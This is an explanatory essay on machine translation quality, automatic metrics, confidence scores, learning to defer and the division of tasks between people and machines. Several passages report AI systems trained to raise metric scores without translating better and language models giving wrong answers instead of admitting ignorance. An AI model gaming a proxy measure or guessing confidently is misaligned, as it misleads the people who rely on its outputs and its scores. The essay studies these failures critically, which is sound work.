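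In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked at where this human reference ranked in the contests of 2022 to 2024, using data in which experts had marked and classified individual errors. It ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second from Japanese into Chinese and eighth from English into Spanish. English into German had two human references, which came sixth and ninth of 19.

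The change is real but probably less abrupt than it sounds. Only English–German appears in all three years, so part of the difference may come from the choice of languages. The quality of the human translations also varies widely. The share of segments in the human reference with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87% across language pairs, and in 2023 the human reference from Chinese into English ranked twelfth of 16.

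Human translators did better in another part of the 2024 evaluation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used a quicker method, in which judges mark errors without classifying them and then give a score from 0 to 100. In seven of 11 language pairs, the human reference was in the winning cluster, the top group whose members the judges' scores could not reliably separate. Being in that group is easier than ranking first, so the two results are compatible.

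Quick judging also misses many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists re-examine English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest without time pressure. The linguists took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds for the contest's judges, and found about seven times as many errors. On their average of accuracy and fluency, the human translation and the best machine translation were practically tied at 83.9. When the researchers counted errors and weighted them by seriousness, two machines did better than the human. They concluded that the best systems may have overtaken people in accuracy while still writing less fluently, whereas the old complaint was that machine translation is smooth but unreliable.

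Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues chose texts for the 2025 contest that were deliberately difficult (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). The human translation reached the top cluster in six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16, and did at least as well as the human translation in ten. The table gives judges' scores out of 100 for some of the pairs.

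| Translation from | Best machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| English into Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech into German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English into Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English into Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English into Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English into Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The translators in the contest were professionals, but their work did not get the revision that a published book or a sworn translation would. So the figures for Russian and German show that a machine can beat one competent person's translation, not that it can beat the best that people can do. The judges also don't always agree. From English into Chinese, where the human translation came eleventh, the correlation between different judges' scores was only 0.23.

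The human translator did much better than the machines in Icelandic, which has few speakers and relatively little text to learn from. Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, has far less text, and many systems wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation did just as badly, and the judges hardly agreed with one another, so the Maasai scores may reflect the quality of the reference and the judging as much as that of the machines.

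Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate in 2025, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The best score for English into Estonian was 71.0 for speech and 96.8 for fiction. The fiction scores are less impressive than they look, because the organisers had too few stories to select difficult ones, and judges who look for errors may give full marks to a translation that loses the author's voice.

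The human evaluation for 2026 covers 48 entries. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the results from the published scores for 16 language pairs. Translations that people made from scratch had the highest average score, whether averaged over segments or over documents. Human post-editing came eighth when averaged over segments and second when averaged over documents.

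The overall averages don't establish that people have regained the lead, because human entries exist for only six of the 16 pairs and the averages compare different sets of texts. A fairer comparison measures both people and systems against Kanojia and colleagues' own entry. That entry scored 5.7 points below from-scratch human translation on the segments where both existed. In the six pairs with human entries, it averaged about 5.3 points below a group of six strong systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. By this rough measure, the human translators and the strong systems were about level, though both of those models now have successors.

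Speech was again harder for machines than for human translators, who scored 83.4 on spoken material and 83.8 on everything else. The team's entry scored 69.2 on the same spoken segments and 80.2 on the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped, from 88.6 on plain text to 74.7 on documents that came with video or screenshots.

This is a very good record for programs that are not based on any accepted theory of translation. Kay's prediction has failed for ordinary written text translated between major languages. But the record consists of test results, and tests can replace a theory only if they measure the right thing under the right conditions.

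### Hitting the measured target and missing the intended one

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers also use metrics, which are programs that score translations automatically. A metric is a proxy target, something measurable that stands in for what people want. Developers can train a system to get high scores from a metric, but if the metric has a weakness, the system may learn to raise its scores without translating better.

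Something like this seems to have happened in the 2025 contest. Before the human evaluation was ready, the organisers published the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), based on metrics. They warned that it might favour systems that produce several translations and use a metric to choose between them. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in this ranking in every language pair but one. Human judges still placed it near the top in several pairs, but considerably lower overall. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that it fell because its developers had used two automatic measures of quality as its training signal.

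The worst case was Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking but human judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Systems in this language pair tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required. A metric that isn't given the target language can give full marks to a fluent and faithful translation into the wrong one.

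Kanojia and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026, when they used metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms in Indonesian, but 51 of the 198 documents meant for Kazakh readers were in Russian. Adding an automatic language check removed all the flagged cases, an easy repair because the fault was easy to describe. The metrics were also poor at choosing between decent translations in the right language. Given two translations of the same passage from the 2025 contest, they agreed with human judges about which was better only 56% to 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

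Many developers now use language models as judges instead. *North Small Translate* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.6 Sol because older metrics no longer track human judgement well. These judges probably have weaknesses of their own. FACET, an entry in the 2026 contest for automatic evaluation, gave human post-editing the best average rank, 1.3, but put from-scratch human translation in the middle, at 13.3. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that the judge may reward polish, or may penalise the freedom of people who translate without a machine draft. Human judges gave from-scratch translation the highest average, so the second explanation looks more likely to me, though the two rankings use different averaging methods.

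Someone with a theory of translation could say in advance what a good metric has to measure. Without such a theory, developers mostly discover what a metric leaves out when a system with excellent scores produces an absurd translation. A formula for choosing students has the same problem. Dawes's sum predicts faculty ratings, and if the faculty overrate students who resemble them, an accurate formula will overrate those students too.

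### New conditions

Even with the right measure, a test shows only that a program works on cases like those tested. The broken leg is a single unusual case, but conditions can also change for everybody at once. Google Flu Trends estimated influenza levels in the United States from Google searches, and for some years it did well. In early 2013 it predicted more than twice as many doctor's visits for flu-like illness as the official figures showed. Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), attributed part of the error to changes Google had made to the search engine, which altered what people typed. The method relied on a correlation, without an understanding of why people search for symptoms, so nothing in it indicated that such changes would matter.

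Translation systems fail less dramatically on material that is too hard for them. A model that the Chinese company Tencent released earlier in 2026 scored around 90 out of 100 on a standard test covering 33 languages. When the company analysed 5,000 of the model's translations of real-world material, 56% contained at least one problem of accuracy, and 21% left something out or added something, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026). Both results can be true, since a long translation with one small mistake counts as having a problem but may still deserve 90 points. Yet a customer who saw only the test score would probably have expected far fewer faulty translations.

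Tencent's next model, from November 2026, reduced the share of samples with mistranslations by 43%. The score for translation between Chinese and 64 languages with relatively little text rose from 64 to 92, nearly as high as for the major languages. If those figures are right, the weakness seen in Icelandic and Maasai is disappearing fast. However, the figures come from automatic judges, and few people have checked how reliable such judges are in languages where the judges also had little text to learn from.

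The lack of a theory is therefore less of an obstacle than Kay expected to building a program, and more of an obstacle to knowing where it can be used. A hospital that wants to send letters in Kazakh can't tell from a contest score or the network's design whether the letters will be safe. It would need people who read Kazakh to check a sample of its own letters, and to check again whenever the program or the kind of letter changed.

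## Can a machine tell which cases it will get wrong?

A hospital that tests a translation program on a sample of its letters learns how often the program is wrong, but not which future letters will contain errors. If the program could identify those letters, translators could check them and send the rest unchecked. Many programs attach a confidence score to each answer, and the score tends to be higher when the answer is right. How reliable the score is depends mostly on whether the new letters resemble the letters used to test it.

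### When should a program hand a case over?

C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, gave the standard rule in 1970, in a paper on pattern recognition. A machine that reads printed characters, for example, can either name a character or leave it to a clerk. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *L*, that a person's review costs *r*, and that the reviewer is always right. If the program has probability *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and handing over costs *r*. The program should therefore answer only if

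*p* > 1 − *r*/*L*.

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 95%. If an error costs only 10, the threshold is 50%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a case wrong with probability *e*, handing it over costs *r* + *eL* on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − *e* − *r*/*L*. With an error cost *L* of 100, a review cost *r* of 5 and reviewers who are wrong 3% of the time, the program should answer whenever it is more than 92% likely to be right.

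The earlier rule for skipping checks used a program's average accuracy. Chow's rule is applied to each case separately, which can save a lot of money. Suppose a program gets 99% of 80 routine letters and 54% of 20 difficult ones right, for an average of 90 out of 100. The table gives the total cost of three policies.

| Policy | Cost if reviewers are always right | Cost if reviewers are wrong 3% of the time |
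|---|---|---|
| The program answers everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The program hands everything over | 500 | 800 |
| The program hands over the 20 difficult letters | 180 | 240 |

An average error rate of 3% may include much higher rates on some letters. Letters that are difficult for a program are often difficult for people too. If reviewers get 20% of the doubtful letters wrong, the threshold for those letters is only 75%, so the program should answer when its confidence is 80%.

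### How well do confidence scores rank answers?

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for a particular letter. A program supplies a score instead, and the usual way to judge the score is to plot error against coverage, the share of cases the program answers itself. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) describes sorting the answers from most to least confident, then going down the list and calculating at each point what share of the answers so far is wrong.

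If the program in the example always gives routine letters higher scores than difficult ones, its error rate stays at about 1% until coverage reaches 80%, then climbs to 10% at full coverage. A perfect score would rank all ten errors last, so the error rate would be zero up to 90% coverage. If the score were unrelated to accuracy, the error rate would be 10% at every level of coverage.

The curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The ranking is enough for an office that can review exactly 20 letters, since it can review the 20 with the lowest scores. But to apply Chow's rule, the office needs calibrated scores, meaning that answers with a score of 95% are right about 95% of the time.

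One way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it whether its own answer is correct and record the probability it assigns to "True". Phalod tried this with five small models on multiple-choice questions. He measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would give 0.5. On a set of difficult science questions, the result for Qwen-7B was 0.886 with the self-check and 0.555 with a score that takes less computation, based on the probability the model assigned to the words of the answer.

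The self-check was much less useful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Qwen-7B improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, and TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means it tended to give its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones. This is probably because a model that has picked up a misconception uses it both to answer the question and to check the answer. Larger models have fewer misconceptions, but the same thing can presumably happen with the ones they have.

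### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the reviewer as having a fixed error rate. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed that a program should also learn which cases the person is good at, an approach known as learning to defer.

Suppose a program has translated two sentences and is 80% sure of each translation. The first contains a pronoun that a human translator would get right 99% of the time. The second contains the name of a chemical compound, which the translator, who isn't a chemist, would get right only 70% of the time. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, the program should hand over the first sentence if its confidence is below 94%, and the second if its confidence is below 65%. Since it is 80% sure of both, it should hand over the first and keep its own translation of the second.

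To learn such a policy, the program works through past cases and receives a penalty for each. If it answers, the penalty is *L* when the answer is wrong and zero when it is right. If it hands the case over, the penalty is *r*, plus *L* if the person got that case wrong. Training adjusts the program to minimize the total penalty. Because the program can hand over cases that people handle well, it doesn't need to be good at them, and training can concentrate on the others.

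These charges are awkward to work with because a tiny adjustment to the program usually changes no decision and so leaves the total unchanged. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag dealt with this by treating "hand over" as one more answer the program could give. Each past case pushes the program towards the right answer and, if the person got the case right, towards handing over as well. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with enough data and a flexible enough program, this method arrives at the best possible policy.

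It is hard to get enough data. For every past case, the method needs the material, the right answer, and what the person answered without seeing the program's attempt. Few organisations keep such records. If translators have only seen the letters a program passed to them, nobody knows how they would have done on the rest. Competent people also make few mistakes. A translator who is wrong 3% of the time makes about 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, which is not many for learning where that translator is weak. A new translator has no record at all. And when a problem is only partly understood, the "right answer" is usually another person's judgement.

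It is easier to teach a program about its own weaknesses, because running it many times on the same question takes little effort. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had small models decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. They let each model try every training question five times. In mathematics, they counted a question as within the model's ability if at least one attempt succeeded. They then trained the model with a reward for each correct decision.

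Without this training, the models tended to attempt questions they couldn't solve. Training raised Qwen3-4B's combined score for the two kinds of decision (1 is perfect) from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. The model learnt nothing about which questions the stronger model was good at, which is the other half of learning to defer.

The training method strongly affects how well a model judges which questions it can solve. When Yang and colleagues trained models to copy correct decisions about when to delegate, instead of rewarding the models for making them, the models kept on average only 34% of their ability in mathematics and 20% in science. The copied decisions were then out of date, because they were based on what the models could do before this training. Another version of Qwen3-4B learnt from a stronger model's explanations. It chose to solve 82.4% of the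 mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but often picked the wrong ones. Only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, slightly fewer than if it had never delegated.

### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

To calibrate a program, somebody collects its scores on cases with known answers and works out how often its answers at each score were right. The result applies to new cases only if the relation between score and accuracy is the same for them.

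The French word *avocat*, for example, means both "lawyer" and "avocado", but a program trained only on court records has only examples where it is translated as "lawyer". The program will probably use "lawyer" with high confidence in a guacamole recipe too, because nothing in its training counts against that translation. A human translator who had met the word only in court would at least suspect that it meant something else in a recipe.

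Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured how badly calibration can fail in this way. They had the model Qwen3-14B answer short factual questions and judge its own answers. They then used 500 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA to convert its judgements into probabilities. The system showed an answer only if its probability of being correct was above a threshold. With a threshold of 65%, fewer than 35% of the answers shown should be wrong.

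On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 40% and got 23% of those wrong, well within the limit. The researchers then tried it on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of questions people typed into Google. It answered 21% of them and got 63% of those wrong. The model and the conversion were the same. Both collections contain short general-knowledge questions, and by most standards the new ones weren't very unfamiliar.

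A stricter threshold of 85% didn't solve the problem. The system answered only two of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions, both correctly, and one of the 500 NQ-Open questions, which it got wrong.

Terven and colleagues got better results by training a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers to learn what the right ones had in common. On TriviaQA, averaged over the two thresholds, this raised coverage from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, 46% of the answers were still wrong at the 65% threshold. The true error rates are somewhat lower on both, because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the answer key. But even after the researchers corrected a sample of the grades, the checker did no better on NQ-Open than a system that never answers.

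One remedy is to detect unfamiliar cases. A program can compare the words of a new text with those in its training material, so one trained on court records would surely flag a recipe. It would have more trouble with *il est convaincu que*, because the words are the same whether *il* refers to a man or a committee. Knowing which differences matter requires knowing something about how pronouns work.

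Another remedy is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This catches answers that are more or less random but, as Terven and colleagues point out, not mistakes that the model makes every time. A program that has seen *avocat* only in legal texts will translate it as "lawyer" however often one asks, even when it means "avocado".

Confidence scores therefore work worst on poorly understood problems, where they would be most useful. When people understand a problem well, they can predict which cases will cause trouble and test the program on those, but otherwise they calibrate it on whatever cases they have.

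### How often do language models guess?

Developers can also tell a language model to abstain when it lacks the information it needs. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested this with 11 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, on 817 TruthfulQA questions. Each model first listed the facts it would need for an answer, then rated its support for each fact from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average rating reached a threshold. The table shows results averaged over all 11 models.

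| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 8.9% | 10.3% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 made almost no difference because very few questions had an average rating in between. Even the strictest threshold prevented only about a third of the errors, and it made the models abstain on about 100 questions, roughly 69 of which they would have answered correctly.

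Giving up 69 right answers to avoid 31 wrong ones may still be worthwhile. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, answering all 817 questions costs about 10,700, abstaining at the strictest threshold costs about 7,800, and handing every question to a reliable person costs only 4,085. By this calculation, Şenol's method is the best of the three only if a review costs between about a tenth and a third as much as an error. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to draw wrong answers, so the method would probably look better on ordinary questions.

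By default, today's leading models differ enormously in how readily they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, shows this with a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

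Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium reasoning setting, has a rate of 4%, as does the earlier Gemini 4 Argon at a high setting. OpenAI's newest models are at the high end. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. These are strong models with a wide knowledge of facts, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain their rates.

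Part of the explanation is probably how developers train and grade their models. If a test rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, a model should attempt every question, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. All but three of the models it tested at the time were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Developers can evidently change this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate for its successor was 59%, but that isn't necessarily a decline in performance, because Artificial Analysis removed many of the easier questions in October.

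The hallucination rate is a poor measure of how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, at 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of around 57%. Fable 5.2 ranks first because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it often gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Caution and accuracy can also go together, since Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high setting, led the same test in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

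A net score that counts one wrong answer against one right answer makes guessing worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure. In Chow's terms, this threshold is right if an error costs twice as much as a review. A hypothetical model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% would answer two of the other 50 wrongly and hand over 48 for review. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 5, this model costs 260 per 100 questions and Fable 5.2 costs about 165. If an error costs 100, the hypothetical model costs 440 and Fable 5.2 about 1,245, so the hospital might be better off with the hypothetical model even though it gets fewer questions right.

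### Do flags help translators?

Even a good confidence score saves work only if people can make use of it. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 42 professional translators who worked from English into Italian or Dutch. Six of them corrected the machine drafts in advance, to show where the drafts needed changing. Another 24 did the main post-editing, and the remaining 12 judged the results. The 24 editors all received the same 64 documents, about 8,700 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, but under four different conditions:

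- **No highlights.** The editors saw the plain draft.
- **Highlights from other translators.** The researchers marked the words that at least two of the three advance translators had changed.
- **Highlights from a trained model.** XCOMET, a program that has learnt from human annotations of translation errors, marked the words it classed as wrong.
- **Highlights from uncertainty.** The researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off and marked the words whose probability varied most.

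No kind of highlight made editors systematically faster, not even highlights from other translators. Speed depended much more on the individual editor, and those who were fast in a warm-up task stayed fast whatever they saw. After allowing for differences between editors and passages, the researchers found that highlights sped up work into Italian but had almost no effect for Dutch.

The effect of highlights also depended on the kind of text. Sarti and colleagues compared editors' work on highlighted drafts with the same editors' later work on plain drafts. With highlights, two-thirds of the editors were slower on the biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on the social media posts. The researchers suggest that editors had to look up highlighted medical terms to check whether they were wrong, whereas they could quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

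Most editors said the highlights hadn't influenced them, but the records suggest otherwise. Editors with highlights changed more than twice as much of the text as those without in translations into Italian, but about a third less in translations into Dutch.

To test the highlights themselves, the researchers checked what share of the changes made by editors with plain drafts fell on words that each method would have marked. The highlights from other translators covered 55% of these changes in Italian and 40% in Dutch. XCOMET covered 35% and 24%, and the uncertainty method 37% and 31%. Random highlights would have covered 18% and 19%. The automatic methods therefore find some of the weak spots but miss most of what editors change. The modest result for the human highlights suggests that translators often disagree about what needs changing, which limits how well any highlighting method can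 do.

Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing "not". The table shows what happened to these errors and the average number of major errors the judges found in a sample of each editor's finished text. The unedited drafts had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
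|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| From other translators | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| From a trained model | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| From uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Editors corrected more of the planted errors when they had highlights, as van Tellingen and colleagues also found in their study of eight translators. But even though the uncertainty method highlighted every planted error, editors left 40% of them in the text. False alarms are a plausible reason. One editor called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others had noticed errors that weren't highlighted, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

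For major errors, editors who saw the uncertainty highlights had the worst result in Italian and the best in Dutch, and the reverse was true for highlights from other translators. With only three editors per condition in each language, much of this is probably due to which editors were in which group. The result for the planted errors is more trustworthy, because all three kinds of highlight improved on the plain draft by a similar amount, but it is based on only 13 errors.

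The study's translation model, NLLB 3.3B, is also much weaker than the models of 2026, and the researchers chose texts that were difficult for it. Drafts with fewer errors would need less highlighting, which might distract editors less. The remaining errors may also be harder for both the program and the editor to detect. The editors worked in a bare interface without their usual glossaries and spellcheckers, which may have slowed them down in all four conditions.

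The editors had to deliver whole documents, so they still had to read the text that wasn't highlighted. A hospital could save that reading time by sending out unflagged letters unchecked, but it would then depend entirely on the flags. In this study, XCOMET and the highlights from other translators each missed more than a third of the planted errors.

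## By what rules have tasks been divided between people and machines?

Flags and confidence scores divide work case by case once a program is running. Designers usually have to decide which tasks the program should do before there is anything to test. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call this decision function allocation, and their most famous advice on it comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control.

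### The Fitts list

Ten psychologists wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) for a US government board that was planning a new system for guiding aircraft. They listed six things that people did better than the machines of the time and five that machines did better. The table gives this "Fitts list", named after the report's editor, Paul Fitts, with a rough judgement of how well each entry still holds.

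| Better in 1951 | Ability | Today |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | Overturned: instruments can count single photons |
| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Largely overturned: programs recognise faces and transcribe speech |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Partly overturned: language models can try many approaches, but don't always notice when none of them is working |
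| People | Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Overturned for storage, and largely for recall, though language models also "recall" things that are false |
| People | Reasoning inductively, from examples to a principle | Largely overturned: machine learning is induction from examples |
| People | Exercising judgement | Partly overturned: even simple formulas out-predict experts in many fields |
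| Machines | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely | Still true |
| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Still true of conventional programs, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time |
| Machines | Storing information briefly and erasing it completely | Still true |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | Still true |
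| Machines | Doing many things at once | Still true |

The only entries on the list that computers have overturned are ones that gave people the advantage. The paragraph on human flexibility used as its example the many ways it could itself have been written. A language model can now produce dozens of versions of a paragraph in a minute or two. The evidence for machines has lasted better. Experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds just to begin levelling the aircraft. An autopilot would have responded much faster.

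The authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They also left costs aside, although they thought any fixed budget probably had one best combination of people and machines.

Beyond the list, they advised that people should have active and interesting tasks, and that machines should generally monitor people, because people are poor at monitoring machines. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways had long worked similarly, with people keeping the traffic moving and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

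### Four rules and an insurance claim

Suppose an insurer wants to automate part of how it handles water damage claims. Somebody has to copy the details from each form and check that the policy was in force. Somebody has to judge, from photographs and a plumber's report, whether a pipe burst suddenly, which the policy covers, or leaked for months, which it doesn't. Somebody also has to telephone claimants whose accounts are inconsistent. A program judges the cause correctly in 92% of claims, and the insurer's adjusters do so in 95%.

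Kaliardos and Hansman describe three rules that designers have used for such choices. One is comparison allocation, which the Fitts list suggests and which gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Under this rule, the program would copy the forms and check the dates, while the adjusters would judge the cause and make the calls.

Under leftover allocation, the insurer automates everything it can and gives people the rest. The program can judge causes, though not quite as well as an adjuster, so it gets that task too, and the adjusters spend their days telephoning people they suspect of lying.

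Under economic allocation, each task goes to the person or the machine according to cost or some broader measure of value. Suppose an insurance adjuster gets 5% of claims wrong and a program gets 8% wrong, but the adjuster's time costs £9 per claim and running the program costs almost nothing. If a wrong decision costs the insurer £100, the average cost per claim is £8 with the program and £14 with the adjuster. If a wrong decision costs £1,000, the averages are £80 and £59. The two are equal when a wrong decision costs £300, so the program should judge small claims, where mistakes cost less than that, and adjusters should judge large ones.

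None of these rules covers what kind of job is left over. People had thought about this separately, in the field of job design. According to a chapter from the National Academies Press, Frederick Taylor in 1911, and the Gilbreths soon after him, argued for designing jobs systematically from knowledge of human movement, fatigue and attention. The later sociotechnical school wanted designers to plan the equipment and the organisation of work together. In 1951, the year of Fitts's report, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described British coal mines where a mechanised method had broken up small teams that used to do the whole job. Each shift now did one part and depended on the others for the rest.

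A designer who wants to leave people a coherent job might have each adjuster follow a claim from the first call to the payment, while the program copies forms and checks dates. The adjuster would judge the cause even in small claims. If an error costs £100, this costs £6 more per claim, but the adjuster can explain the decision to the claimant and stays in practice for the large claims.

The rules therefore lead to the same choice for copying forms but different choices for judging causes. Kaliardos and Hansman give several reasons why such rules have rarely worked in practice. Designers often can't define what "best" means for the whole system. The insurer, for example, cares about speed, fairness, fraud and complaints, but has no agreed way of trading one against another. Designers also have trouble predicting how people will think about a task, and the best choice for each part may not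 produce the best whole system.

Designers can avoid a fixed division by letting the person or the program change who does a task during the work. A driver does this by turning cruise control on or off, and a program does it by handing its doubtful cases to a person. But switching makes a system more complicated, and in most systems designers still have to allocate most functions in advance.

### Levels and stages of automation

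The rules described so far assign each task to either a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten intermediate arrangements. The table paraphrases the version in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
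| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

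The scale is mainly about who has authority, so a program could move along it without becoming more accurate. At level 5, the claims program pays £800 when an adjuster clicks "approve". At level 6, it pays at five o'clock unless an adjuster objects. The adjuster can stop the payment in both cases, but if nobody looks at the screen that day, only the level 6 program pays the claims.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, because a single number is too crude to describe a system that does several kinds of work.

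The collision-avoidance system on an airliner, for example, is highly automated at the first two stages. It detects nearby aircraft and calculates whether any is dangerously close, without help from the pilot. It then announces a single manoeuvre, such as a climb, which is level 4 for deciding. On many aircraft the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, which is level 1 for acting. By contrast, with the surgical robots that Cummings described in 2014, the surgeon examined the tissue through a camera and decided on every movement, and the robot carried it out. Cummings thought more automation would have to wait for better sensors, because a robot can't correct its own errors if it can't detect them reliably.

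Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effects on people, such as how much work operators have left and whether they still know what is going on. Designers would then consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of errors.

Both versions of the scale may suggest that more automation means less human control. Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that a system can have high levels of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses what to photograph and when. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with the researcher David Kaber that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators actually do, so the models' predictions may fail outside the laboratory.

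### Can one replace a person task by task?

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan asked why more than a decade of work since Fitts's report had produced no adequate method of allocating functions between people and machines. He blamed the practice of comparing the two. A comparison, he argued, requires describing the task in terms that apply to both, such as speed or the number of errors. But if engineers can describe a task that way, they can generally build a machine that does it better, so the comparison leads to removing the person. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary rather than comparable. Because machines are consistent and people are flexible, he thought designers should work out how each can make up for what the other lacks.

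Fitts had reached a similar view a year earlier, when he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list". He also thought that if a machine couldn't match a person at some function, this showed only that psychologists didn't yet understand how the person did it.

Neural networks have weakened half of Jordan's argument. He assumed that engineers need an exact description of a task before they can automate it, but a network can learn from examples to judge photographs of burst pipes, even though nobody can state the rule. People and machines are now comparable on many tasks that nobody can describe. His other point, that people and machines complement each other, still makes sense. An adjuster who is less accurate than the program may still be useful if she catches mistakes it makes, though only measurement can show whether the two together do better than the program alone.

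Dekker and Woods (2002) went further with the substitution objection. They argued that lists of who does what cannot work, because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Suppose the insurer automates only the copying of forms. While copying them, adjusters used to notice when the same plumber's name appeared in a dozen claims. Nobody had listed this as a task, so nobody assigned it to the program or to anyone else.

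I think the two camps are closer on this objection than they seem. Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and Fitts's report gave an example. New boards for tracking flights prevented assistants from seeing what the controller was doing, so they no longer learnt the controller's job by watching. The report warned that the government might have to set up special schools to train controllers. The camps disagree about whether designers should divide the tasks first and then look for such effects, or start with the people and machines as a single system.

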